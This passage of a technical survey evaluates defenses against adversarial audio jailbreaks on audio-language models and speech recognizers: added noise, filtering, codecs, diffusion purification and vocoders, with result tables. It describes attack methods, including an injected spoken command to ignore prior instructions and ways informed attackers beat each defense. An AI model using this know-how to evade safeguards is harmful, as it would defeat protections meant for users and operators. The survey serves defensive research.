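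Each recording got three draws of random noise, but a user who sends a question once gets only one. At 60 dB, the success rate for one draw is between 7.4%, if each of the 35 recordings failed on only one draw, and 22.2%, if each failed on all three. Perturbations transferred from the researchers' own models succeeded on 6.3% and 10.4% of the same recordings, so a single draw of random noise may be no more effective than these attacks.

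Oddly, noise at 60 dB did as much harm as noise with more than 30 times its amplitude. SpeechGPT gave a safe and relevant answer to only 44% of the harmful questions before noise was added, so perhaps its refusals are so weak that any change to a recording can undo them. Some answers might also have changed on a second run without noise, and rerunning the unaltered recordings three times would show how often that happens.

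For S-Mistral-FT, adding noise at 30 dB to unattacked questions produced jailbreaks in 7.3% of cases over three draws, or at least 2.4% per draw. Attacked recordings with the same noise produced jailbreaks in 2.2% of cases. The few remaining successes on this model are therefore no more than the noise would cause by itself, and adding more noise would not remove them.

Other audio models seem less affected by noise when the harmful request is otherwise unaltered. Djanibekov and colleagues added random noise to plain harmful requests, which Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni reliably refused, and got no jailbreaks. But Wang and colleagues found that noise made Qwen2-Audio more likely to comply when the recordings already contained some other change of voice or signal. *SARSteer* (2025) treats Gaussian noise as an attack in its own right. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 and no defense, Qwen2-Audio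 gave harmful answers to 27% of the requests in the Figstep-audio benchmark, compared with 24% for an optimized perturbation.

Vision-language models show the effect more consistently. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* tested them with written prompts that invite toxic text, each paired with an image. Adding Gaussian noise to the image raised the rate of toxic output in all seven models. At the strongest noise setting, the rate rose from 36.8% to 46.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 45.4% to 48.5% for LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B.

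This is probably because developers teach models to refuse mostly with clean inputs. In the same study, a version of InternVL2-8B with ordinary safety training produced toxic output 27.7% of the time with clean images and 39.9% with noisy ones. After training that included noisy images, the figures were 29.9% and 34.5%, so noise still raised the rate, but by less than 5 points instead of 12. An operator who cannot retrain the model needs to measure this gap by sending it harmful requests that no attacker has altered, several times each with and without noise. If the noisy versions get more harmful answers, the defense is making the model less safe against the most common kind of misuse in order to protect it from a rare one.

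### Choosing the level and shape of the noise

More noise disrupts more attacks but also damages the speech. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), the defense depends mainly on the model itself tolerating Gaussian noise, so the researchers trained their recognizer on noisy speech. If retraining isn't possible, *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* suggests running a speech-enhancement step after adding the noise. This step also reduced transcription errors on noisy speech, though somewhat less than training did.

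In the SpeechGuard results, noise at 48 dB captures most of the protection, so it is a reasonable starting point for a similar model facing similar attacks. However, Peri and colleagues found that their models gave fewer helpful answers to harmless questions even at 60 dB. The results also offer little evidence about louder attacks. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) tested noise at 15 dB on a speech recognizer, averaging over five noisy copies. Against a perturbation with an L2 limit of 0.5, the noise cut the word error rate from 57% to 30%. With a limit of 1.5, the rate fell only from 88% to 71%. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that Gaussian noise protected models that clean up speech reasonably well, but only when it was loud enough to harm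 their normal performance.

The overall signal-to-noise ratio also doesn't show how unevenly white noise affects speech. Suppose that 80% of a speaker's energy lies below 1 kHz and 1% lies between 4 and 8 kHz, the range that contains much of the sound of an "s" or "f". White noise is spread evenly from 0 to 8 kHz. If the overall ratio is 24 dB, the ratio is about 32 dB below 1 kHz but only 7 dB between 4 and 8 kHz. The noise therefore barely affects the vowels but is much stronger relative to some consonants.

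A defender could concentrate the noise at the frequencies where the attack is strongest, instead of using white noise. Mehlman and colleagues compared 100 attacked recordings with their clean originals and found that the perturbations were strongest at low frequencies. They added noise to the mel spectrogram in the same proportions across frequencies, then turned the result back into sound with a vocoder, a model that generates a waveform from a spectrogram. They also retrained the recognizer to cope with the vocoder's output, which an operator using somebody else's model could not do. These are the word error rates under two attacks. Lower is better, and a rate can exceed 100% if the recognizer inserts extra words.

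| Defense | L2 attack, limit 1.5 | L-infinity attack, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 115.4% |
| Vocoder without noise | 84.2% | 104.0% |
| Vocoder with shaped noise | 52.4% | 65.6% |
| Vocoder with equal noise in every band | 64.0% | 25.8% |

Shaping the noise helped against the L2 attack, the type the researchers had used to work out the shape, but it was much worse than equal noise against the other attack. An attacker who could choose between the two attacks would get nearly the same result against either defense (64.0% or 65.6%), so shaping gains nothing in the worst case.

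Adversarial perturbations also differ too much in frequency for noise concentrated in one range to disrupt them all. Chen, Kim and colleagues analyzed the AdvWave-P jailbreak by frequency band and found that more than half of the perturbation's energy was above 2.5 kHz, so noise concentrated at low frequencies would largely miss it. Unless a defender knows which attack to expect, equal noise in every band is safer.

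## Filtering, resampling and compressing the audio

Filters, resampling and codecs discard chosen parts of a recording, whereas added noise disturbs every part a little. A perturbation that depends on the discarded parts stops working. These methods are normally deterministic, which makes them easy to test but also helps attackers, because a file that has worked once will reach the model as exactly the same sound the next time.

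### What each transformation discards

A digital recording can only contain frequencies up to half its sampling rate. Lowering the rate therefore removes everything above half the new rate, and raising it again doesn't bring the lost frequencies back. To take a ten-second recording from 16 kHz to 8 kHz and back, software does the following:

1. Filter out everything above 4 kHz.
2. Keep every second sample, which leaves 80,000 of the 160,000.
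3. Estimate the missing samples by interpolation, so that the model gets the 16 kHz it expects.

The recording keeps its length, speed and pitch, but the upper half of its spectrum is empty, so a tone at 6 kHz disappears. If the defender skips the low-pass filter, that tone reappears at 2 kHz, among the speech frequencies, and part of the perturbation would remain in the recording. The model loses less than half of its input because the mel scale gives high frequencies fewer bands, with roughly 30 of 128 above 4 kHz. The result sounds like an old telephone call, in which "s" and "f" are hard to tell apart.

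This round trip would remove a little over a third of the energy of AdvWave-P, the perturbation that Chen, Kim and colleagues analyzed by frequency. That may be enough against an attacker who doesn't expect it, since deleting the top band alone stopped most of the attacks. In a smaller test with 50 requests, the researchers deleted random continuous stretches covering half of the mel scale, and on average only 1.5% of the attacks still worked. But they again left the speech itself unfiltered.

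A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, as resampling does, with a cutoff that the defender can set freely. A band-pass filter also removes the lowest frequencies. Shelf filters turn down the frequencies beyond a threshold without removing them completely. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) sets the thresholds separately for each recording. It computes the average frequency of each short window, weighted by amplitude, and takes the median $C$ over all windows. It then turns down everything above $1.5C$ or below $0.1C$ by 30 dB. If $C$ is 1,500 Hz, frequencies above 2,250 Hz or below 150 Hz keep about 3% of their amplitude.

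Turning frequencies down protects less than removing them, because an attacker can make those parts of the perturbation louder to compensate. The attacker also has some control over thresholds that depend on the recording, because adding high-pitched sound raises $C$ and therefore the frequency at which the filter starts to work.

Quantization rounds each sample to one of a few allowed values. With 6 bits there are 64 values between −1 and 1, about 0.031 apart. Rounding mostly doesn't erase a perturbation of 0.001, even though the perturbation is much smaller than this spacing. About 3% of the samples lie close enough to a rounding boundary for the perturbation to push them across, and each of those changes by 0.031, so the average change is still 0.001. Rounding also adds an error that works much like noise. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.05, this error is only about 15 dB quieter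 than the speech, which makes it louder than any of the noise in the SpeechGuard experiment. Rounding does erase perturbations in pauses, where every sample is close to zero, but it erases faint consonants as well.

Spectral gating is a common way to remove background hiss. It works on the spectrogram, one frequency band at a time:

1. Estimate the background level in each band, from a stretch without speech if there is one and otherwise from the whole recording.
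2. Set a threshold $T_f = \mu_f + k\sigma_f$, where $\mu_f$ is the average background level in band $f$ in decibels, $\sigma_f$ is its standard deviation and $k$ is a constant such as 1.5.
3. Turn down every cell of the spectrogram that falls below its band's threshold.
4. Smooth the boundaries between the cells, to avoid audible artifacts, and convert the result back into a waveform.

If the background in one band averages −60 dB and varies by 4 dB, the threshold is −54 dB. The gate removes a perturbation from the gaps between words and from bands that the speaker isn't using at that moment. Where the speech is loud, the gate stays open and the perturbation passes through with the speech. An audible attack can also exceed the threshold by itself, in which case the gate lets it through.

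MP3, AAC and Opus are lossy codecs, which save space by storing sound inexactly. An uncompressed 16-bit recording at 16 kHz takes 256 kilobits per second. An MP3 at 24 kilobits per second has only 1.5 bits for each sample, so the encoder has to store some parts of the sound less precisely than others. It converts short blocks of sound into frequency components and estimates how much error a listener would notice in each band. Loud sounds hide quieter ones at nearby frequencies, which is called masking, so the encoder can round the hidden components coarsely or drop them. At low bit rates it usually drops the highest frequencies.

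AAC works the same way but divides the frequencies more finely. Opus combines a similar coder with one designed for speech, which represents the sound using a filter that imitates the vocal tract. Browser voice calls normally use Opus, so speech from a web application has often been compressed before any defense is applied.

An ideal codec of this kind would remove everything people can't hear, including any inaudible perturbation. But real perturbations needn't be inaudible. As Chen, Kim and colleagues point out, AdvWave-P doesn't constrain its perturbation to stay below the masking threshold. Parts of the perturbation may therefore be audible enough for an encoder to keep.

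### MP3 and WaveGuard in speech recognition

These defenses come from research on speech recognizers. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested MP3 on a recognizer that transcribes whole sentences. A recognizer trained on uncompressed audio had a character error rate (the word error rate computed letter by letter) of 17.8% on clean speech and 62.2% on attacked speech. Compressing the attacked speech to 24 kilobits per second lowered the rate to 57.4%, reversing only about a tenth of the increase caused by the attack.

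The paper's headline figure, a 19% relative reduction in error rate, overstates the effect of compression. It is measured from 70.5%, the error rate when the researchers fed the attack straight into the recognizer as altered spectrogram features. Most of the improvement came from turning those features back into sound, before any compression.

MP3 compression also made ordinary speech harder to recognize. With a low rumble 30 dB quieter than the speech, the recognizer's error rate was 17.9%, almost the same as for clean speech, but compression raised it to 25.3%. With white noise at 10 dB, compression raised it from 32.7% to 51.2%. This damage might have hidden some of the benefit against attacks. However, a recognizer trained on 24-kilobit MP3s, which should cope better with compression, benefited about as little, with its error rate on attacked audio falling from 60.5% to 55.3%.

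Most perturbations in the experiment were louder than the speech itself, so a codec designed to discard inaudible sound would not be expected to remove them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about quiet perturbations. Attackers can also optimize perturbations to survive MP3 compression, although *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that this required making them about 15 dB louder, or 5.6 times the amplitude.

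Hussain and colleagues used the transformations to detect attacks instead of repairing the audio. Their detector, WaveGuard, transcribes a recording $x$ and a transformed copy $g(x)$, then counts the character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other. It flags the recording if the difference exceeds a threshold. The two transcripts should be nearly identical for ordinary speech and differ more when the transformation disrupts an attack. In one example, the recognizer transcribed the attacked recording as "hey google" and the transformed copy as "this is no place for you", the words actually spoken.

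The researchers tested 100 recordings under each of four attacks. In three of them, the attacker wanted the recognizer to output a chosen phrase, and in the fourth, a universal perturbation garbled whatever the speaker said. They then repeated the test with an attacker who knew the transformation and required both the original and the transformed copy to produce the chosen phrase. An accuracy of 50% is chance. The last column gives the peak level of the informed attacker's perturbation, which was 45 dB below the speech when there was no defense.

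| Transformation | Accuracy, chosen-phrase attacks | Accuracy, universal attack | Accuracy, informed attacker | Informed attacker's perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 6 kHz and back | 100% | 88% | 50% | 33 dB below speech |
| Quantization to 6 bits | 95–99% | 88% | 50% | 37 dB below speech |
| Shelf filters | 99.5–100% | 86% | 50% | 44 dB below speech |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 100% | 92% | 95.5% | 29 dB below speech |
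| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 83% | 86% | 29 dB below speech |

The shelf filters looked almost perfect until the attacker knew about them, but then the attacker only had to make the perturbation about 1 dB louder. Resampling held up best of the three simple transformations, requiring a perturbation about 13 dB louder, but the detector still failed. The transcripts of attacked recordings then changed less than those of ordinary speech. A defender could start flagging recordings that seem too stable, but an attacker could adapt to that as well.

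The last two transformations rebuild the sound from a compact description. Converting speech to a mel spectrogram discards the phase, which is how the waves at different frequencies line up, so software must estimate it to produce a waveform. Linear predictive coding keeps 20 numbers per window describing the vocal tract and replaces the rest with noise. An informed attacker could still defeat both, but only with clearly audible perturbations, 15 to 17 dB below the speech. These results support regenerating speech instead of filtering it.

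WaveGuard adds little delay if the operator can run two transcriptions in parallel. On an ordinary processor, resampling took an average of 0.15 seconds, filtering 0.035 and quantization 0.001, while the two recognizers in the study took 2.5 and 4.2 seconds.

The method doesn't transfer easily to audio-language models. A jailbreak needs to change the model's reply but may leave the transcript unchanged, as some of the perturbations against SALMONN did. A defender would have to compare replies instead, for example by flagging a recording if the model refuses one version of it and answers the other. But replies vary between runs, and even harmless changes to a recording can determine whether the model refuses. The detector would probably need a looser threshold than WaveGuard's and therefore miss more attacks.

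### Tests on audio-language models

Compressing audio with a codec is not an established defense for these models. The survey by Feng and colleagues lists only added noise as a way to remove perturbations, and its experiments use codec conversion as one of the random edits in a Best-of-N attack. An operator who compresses every recording could therefore make the model answer some harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

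Sadasivan and colleagues tested three transformations on the four-second noise clip that made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen". No sample in the clip exceeded a tenth of the maximum amplitude. They tested both the original file and a phone recording of it played through a laptop's loudspeaker. Each figure is the share of ten runs in which the model produced the phrase.

| Transformation | Setting | Original file | Recorded on a phone |
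|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% |
| Change of sample rate | 0.4× or 0.6× | 0% | 0% |
| | 0.8× | 100% | 0% |
| | 1.2× | 100% | 0% |
| | 1.4× | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral gating | 25%, 50% or 75% reduction | 100% | 100% |
| | 100% reduction | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec | 1.5, 3, 6 or 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| | 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec stopped the clip completely at every setting but one. Gating worked only at full strength and only on the phone recording. Partial gating may have failed because it turns the quiet cells down without silencing them. At a 75% setting, the usual software leaves them at a quarter of their amplitude. Chen, Kim and colleagues likewise found that turning down a whole perturbation barely reduced its effect.

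The results for sample rate are harder to explain. Lowering the rate removes high frequencies and raising it removes nothing, but the clip still failed at 1.4×. The model may have treated the new samples as if they were still at 16 kHz, which would slow the sound down at 1.4×, speed it up at 0.6×, and shift every frequency. If so, the table shows the effect of changing the speed and is little evidence about resampling to 8 kHz and back, which doesn't change speed or pitch.

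The phone recording was easier to stop in every case where the two versions gave different results. It still worked every time without a transformation, but playback had probably left it so close to failing that any further change would break it. A defender who tests only recorded attacks will overestimate how well a transformation stops attacks in uploaded files.

All these figures come from one clip and one target phrase. Even for that clip, no successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Sadasivan and colleagues also played the clip to the model without anyone speaking, so the results don't show how well the model would understand a question after the same treatment.

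*AudioJailbreak* reports much less encouraging results for conventional codecs. Chen and colleagues tested their attack against AAC, MP3 and added noise, using two kinds of attacker. The strong attacker controls the whole spoken request and wants a harmful answer. The weak attacker can only play a sound after someone else's request, and in the main experiments wants the model to answer a harmless question with a fixed, rude refusal. They tried each recording ten times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked.

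With these defenses in place, the strong attacker still succeeded on more than 20% of the requests and the weak attacker on more than 90%. Without a defense, the weak attack almost always succeeded, and the basic form of the strong attack, optimized for one request at a time, succeeded on 54% to 100% of requests, depending on the model. So compression may have stopped many of the strong attacks but very few of the weak ones.

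Success rates for a single attempt could be as low as 2% for the strong attacker and 9% for the weak one, although without a defense, the weak attack usually worked on every attempt.

### Why the results disagree

EnCodec almost always stopped one audible attack, while AAC and MP3 hardly affected another. The attacks also differed in loudness, content and how the attackers had prepared them.

Loudness is probably a large part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues let the weak attacker use the full range of valid amplitudes, ten times the limit on the "Hey Qwen" clip. The strong attacker also had the full range when attacking a single request, but a perturbation meant to work on many requests had to stay within 0.02. An MP3 encoder allocates bits to sounds a listener would notice, so it preserves a loud attack about as accurately as speech. A perturbation 60 dB below the speech would get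 far fewer bits. MP3 might therefore work much better against the quiet attacks in *SpeechGuard* than against those in *AudioJailbreak*, and a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

In the basic version of the weak attack, the added sound also includes a spoken command to ignore the earlier instruction and give the chosen reply. Another version speeds up this command. A codec that preserves speech will preserve the command, but the command isn't sufficient by itself. In one example, GPT-4o-Audio ignored the unperturbed command and answered the user's question correctly. Other versions hide the perturbation in music, sound effects or a harmless question, so surviving words can't explain their success.

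Training an attack for playback in rooms can also prepare it for filters, because echoes strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, as filters do. *AudioJailbreak* can include five randomly chosen rooms in each step of the optimization. Without this training, the weak attack failed every time over the air, even though its loudness was unlimited. Room training should help more against mild filters than against a steep cutoff at 4 kHz, since no ordinary room removes everything above a certain frequency.

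Sadasivan and colleagues instead trained their clip with random time shifts, added noise and the deletion of random frequency bands. Deleting bands made the biggest difference. When played through a loudspeaker, the clip never worked if it had been trained with time shifts alone or with shifts and noise. It worked 70% of the time when trained with shifts and deleted bands, and 100% with all three. Spectral gating also deletes patches of the spectrogram, which may be why it did so little against this clip. EnCodec rebuilds the waveform from learned codes, unlike anything in the clip's training.

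Results from speech recognition suggest that optimizing an attack for room acoustics helps it survive but doesn't protect it from every transformation. One attack was optimized using simulated rooms, and the WaveGuard detector still caught it 95% to 100% of the time. But detection only requires the transcript to change. When Hussain and colleagues quantized a recording attacked in this way, "hey google cancel my medical appointment" became "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". That change is enough to flag the recording, but a defense that cleans the audio and passes it on would have given the model nearly the whole command.

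The bit rate may matter as much as the type of codec. Even EnCodec became unreliable at 24 kilobits per second, so there is no reason to expect much from any codec at a high bit rate. To separate the effects of the codec from those of the attack, researchers would need to run both attacks through MP3, AAC and EnCodec at the same bit rates and check whether the model still understands ordinary questions in each case. Until defenders have such results for their own model, it is safer to treat a conventional codec as an easily added obstacle to quiet attacks not prepared for compression, and to assume that loud attacks will get through.

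## Regenerating the speech with diffusion models, vocoders and neural codecs

Regeneration uses a model trained on natural speech to build a new recording that resembles the incoming one, whereas a filter deletes the same frequencies whatever they contain. Natural speech doesn't contain adversarial perturbations, so the new recording shouldn't either. Mehlman and colleagues describe this as a way to "discard" adversarial content. The defender can rebuild the sound from a noisy version of the original, its spectrogram, a list of codes or, at the extreme, a transcript.

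Most of the evidence in this section comes from tests on speech recognition and speaker recognition systems, because researchers have rarely tested these methods on audio-language models.

### How diffusion purification works

Developers train a diffusion model by adding Gaussian noise to clean speech in many small steps and teaching a neural network to estimate the noise at each step. The trained model can then generate speech from pure noise by removing a little of it at a time. To purify an incoming recording, the defender adds some noise to it, then has the model remove the noise using only the last steps of this process.

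A schedule of small numbers $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_N$ sets how much noise each step adds. Let $\alpha_n = 1 - \beta_n$, and let $\bar\alpha_n$ be the product of $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_n$. For a recording $x$, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a stopping step $t^*$, far below $N$.
2. Jump straight to that step by mixing the recording with Gaussian noise $z$ of standard deviation 1:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\; z$$

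3. Work back from $n = t^*$ to $n = 1$. At each step the network estimates the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_n, n)$, and the defender subtracts part of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise $z'$:

$$x_{n-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_n}}\left(x_n - \frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_n, n)\right) + \sigma_n z'$$

4. Pass $x_0$ to the model.

With a typical schedule of 200 steps, in which $\beta_n$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 after one step, 0.024 after three and 0.074 after ten. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.05, these give signal-to-noise ratios of 14, 6 and −3 dB. Even one step adds much louder noise than any in the SpeechGuard experiment, and ten steps make the noise louder than the speech.

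If $t^*$ is too small, much of the perturbation's effect survives, but if it is too large, the noise covers the consonants and the model has to fill them in. The result may be clear, natural speech with different words, which is harder to notice than ordinary distortion.

### AudioPure

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for audio, under the name AudioPure, in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. It defended a classifier, not a language model. The classifier identified which of the ten digits a speaker had said in a recording of about one second. AudioPure purified the recordings with DiffWave, an existing diffusion model for waveforms, using three steps.

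They proved that clean and attacked recordings become statistically harder to tell apart as $t^*$ grows. The theorem doesn't give a rate, and at three steps someone who knew the perturbation could still detect it easily. A perturbation that changes each of 16,000 samples by 0.002 has an L2 size of 0.25, about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction. The defense therefore also depends on how the diffusion model and the classifier respond to the perturbation that remains.

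The table shows the classifier's accuracy. The white-box attacker knew about each defense and optimized for 100 steps, with a limit of 0.002 per sample or an equivalent L2 limit. Adversarial training means training the classifier on attacked recordings.

| Defense | No attack | White-box, L-infinity | White-box, L2 | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
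| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

AudioPure did best against both white-box attacks, while the filter did not help. The attacker computed gradients through the whole purification process. Letting the attacker also average over many random draws of the noise, a method called expectation over transformation, barely changed the result.

These are serious tests, but 84% may be too high. To save memory, the attacker recomputed the reverse process while calculating the gradient instead of storing it, which can introduce errors when there are only a few steps. A more exact gradient might produce a stronger attack. The defense also did worse on a second dataset, which had four keywords and recordings of different lengths. On that dataset, two steps of purification gave 91% accuracy without an attack and 61% with one.

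The researchers varied the number of steps using a weaker, ten-step attack. These are the accuracies for different limits on the change to each sample:

| Attack limit | No purification | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 90% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 76% | 89% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 70% | 85% | 84% | 74%* |
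| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 21% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

\* This figure is for seven steps. With ten steps, the accuracy was 68%.

One diffusion step works best against the weakest attack but is useless against the strongest. A defender who doesn't know how strong the attack will be has to compromise on a setting such as five steps, which lowers accuracy against weak attacks. Even with five steps, accuracy fell to 42% at a perturbation limit of 0.03 and to zero at 0.05. People would clearly hear a perturbation that loud, but an attacker who doesn't need to hide it can still use it.

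### How much the denoising adds

Later work on speaker verification, which decides whether a voice belongs to the person it claims to be, suggests that most of AudioPure's protection comes from the noise it adds. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran AudioPure with and without its reverse process. They measured the equal error rate, for which lower is better. This is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers at the same rate.

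| Defense | No attack | Attacker unaware of the defense | Attacker aware of the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| AudioPure, noise only | 2.80% | 4.05% | – |
| Plain Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| Diffusion model without added noise | 1.65% | 28.15% | – |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
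| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Against an attacker unaware of the defense, adding plain noise worked as well as the full method. The diffusion model that started directly from the attacked recording, without added noise, did far worse. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (2023), which introduced that model, had reported a much better error rate of 4.3% under a different attack, but plain noise reached 5.0% in the same test.

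AudioPure hardly denoised anything here, so the comparison doesn't prove that denoising is useless. Its output had a signal-to-distortion ratio of 12.5 dB, against 12.4 dB for recordings with plain noise added. The published formula may explain this, because it adds fresh noise even in the last step. With the schedule above, that step adds as much noise as a single forward step.

An attacker who knew about the defense did much more damage to the plain-noise defense than to AudioPure. AudioPure's reverse process may provide real protection, or it may only make the gradient harder to follow. The attacks that beat plain noise had almost no effect once the researchers removed the noise, with an error rate of 2.4%. A perturbation that works through random noise would normally work without it too, so these attacks may have depended on particular draws of the noise.

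Bai and colleagues' own method replaces part of the random noise with noise that a neural network generates for each recording. They trained this network on clean and attacked speech so that a fixed verification system would still recognize the speaker afterwards. The main gain was on ordinary recordings, where the error rate rose only to 1.75%, compared with 2.90% for AudioPure. The method also worked with three verification systems not used in training. A defender adapting it to jailbreaks would need attacked recordings and a different training goal, such as keeping the model's answers to harmless questions the same, which makes it less convenient than a defense that needs no training.

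Other variants choose the amount of noise for each recording instead of fixing $t^*$. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) does this for systems that detect synthetic speech. In Bai and colleagues' tests, an adaptive version of AudioPure did no better than the fixed one (4.05% against 3.85%).

Spoken questions are also longer than the recordings some of these models accept. The diffusion model in *De-AntiFake* (2025), which removes perturbations meant to prevent voice cloning, processes one second of audio (16,000 samples) at a time. A ten-second question would have to be split into ten pieces, and some of the splits would fall in the middle of words. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) applies diffusion to whole sentences and, like WaveGuard, flags recordings whose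 transcript changes too much after purification.

### Vocoder resynthesis

In vocoder resynthesis, the defender converts the waveform to a mel spectrogram, which discards the phase, and a neural vocoder generates a new waveform from the spectrogram. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021) expect the vocoder to bring an attacked recording closer to natural speech because it has learned from real speech.

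Discarding the phase probably doesn't help much by itself. Most audio-language models also compute a mel spectrogram, so they never use the phase directly. A perfect vocoder would return a waveform with the same spectrogram, including the attacker's changes. The protection has to come from the vocoder's errors and smoothing, and from using a coarser spectrogram than the model does. Wu, Hsu and colleagues used 80 bands, compared with 128 in Qwen3-Omni.

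Their results suggest that the distortion from resynthesis matters more than a learned model of speech. They compared the neural vocoder with Griffin-Lim, an older algorithm that estimates phase without any training on speech. Under the weakest of four attacks, the vocoder reduced the equal error rate from 74% to 30%, and Griffin-Lim reduced it to 27%. Under the strongest, the error rate was still 88% with either method. The researchers concluded that resynthesis doesn't work as a direct defense for speaker verification, but it was much better at detecting attacks. By comparing the verification score before and after resynthesis, they caught 89% to 99.8% of attacked recordings while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine ones. The neural vocoder was better than Griffin-Lim at detection because it changed genuine speech less.

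Vocoders have done better at protecting speech recognizers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* tested attacks that make a recognizer output a sentence of the attacker's choice. The table gives word error rates for two recognizers, measured against the words spoken and against the attacker's sentence. A high rate in the last column means the attacker failed.

| Recognizer and defense | No attack | Attacked, against the true words | Attacked, against the attacker's sentence |
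|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, none | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| Espresso, none | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Espresso, vocoder | 5.3% | 37.4% | 100.1% |

The vocoder completely blocked the attacker's sentence but recovered only part of what the speaker had said. This could be acceptable for a jailbreak defense, since the attacker's own request doesn't need to be preserved. It is worse when the attacker adds sound to someone else's question, because the model may then answer a different question from the one that person asked.

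In a further test, the attacker also computed gradients through the vocoder. The researchers ran this test on a version of DeepSpeech 2 that they had trained on noisy speech. The attacker still couldn't make the model output the chosen sentence, and the transcripts had a 93% error rate when compared with it. But the error rate against the words actually spoken rose from 37% to 98%, so the vocoder no longer protected the speech from being mistranscribed.

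The measured accuracy of a defended system can depend heavily on how the attacker computes the gradient, so even a published figure near 99% is hard to interpret without that detail. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) used a vocoder to protect a system that identified which of 40 people was speaking. Under one strong attack, the undefended system was right 1.4% of the time. With the vocoder, accuracy rose to 98.8% when the attacker treated the vocoder as if it changed nothing, but only to 37.5% when the attacker computed its exact gradient. Under another attack, which could change each audio sample by at most 0.01, using the exact gradient lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 0.8%.

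Adding loud noise before the vocoder raised the accuracies against attacks using exact gradients to 92.8% and 86.7%. Most of this robustness seems to come from the noise, because noise without a vocoder gave accuracies of 96.9% and 97.7% on a system that the researchers had retrained to handle it.

Joshi and colleagues also found that the vocoder's training data mattered. They compared a public vocoder, trained on a small set of voices, with one trained on a large and varied collection. Under a loud attack that used approximated gradients, accuracy was 64% with the public vocoder and 97% with the other. On ordinary speech, accuracy was 96.4% with the public vocoder and 99.5% with the other. An operator should check that a vocoder was trained on voices, languages and microphones like those of its users.

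### Neural codecs

A neural codec compresses speech into codes and rebuilds it from them. An encoder $E$ first turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors. The codec then replaces each vector with entries from several fixed lists, called codebooks. It picks the nearest entry in the first codebook, subtracts it, looks up the remainder in the second codebook, and so on:

$$r_1 = E(x), \qquad q_k = \text{the entry of codebook } k \text{ nearest to } r_k, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

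Finally, a decoder generates a waveform from the sum $q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_K$. The first codebooks capture the broad features of the sound and later ones add detail. A perturbation too small to change which entries are nearest does not change the decoder's output. Using more codebooks preserves more of the speech, but also more of the attack. This fits the results of Sadasivan and colleagues, whose clip got past EnCodec only at 24 kilobits per second, a setting that uses 32 codebooks.

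*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested how the number of codebooks in a codec affects protection. It attacked the speech recognizers Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 with perturbations meant to cause any transcription error. Without an attack or a codec, the word error rate was 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0. The table gives the rates under attack, with the limit on the change to each sample in brackets. All the codecs ran at about 4.5 kilobits per second except MP3, which ran at 8.

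| Codec | Whisper, unaware attacker (0.001) | wav2vec 2.0, unaware attacker (0.001) | Whisper, approximated gradient (0.005) | Whisper, approximated gradient (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% | – | – |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% | 59.2% | 107.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% | 55.1% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 16.1% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% |

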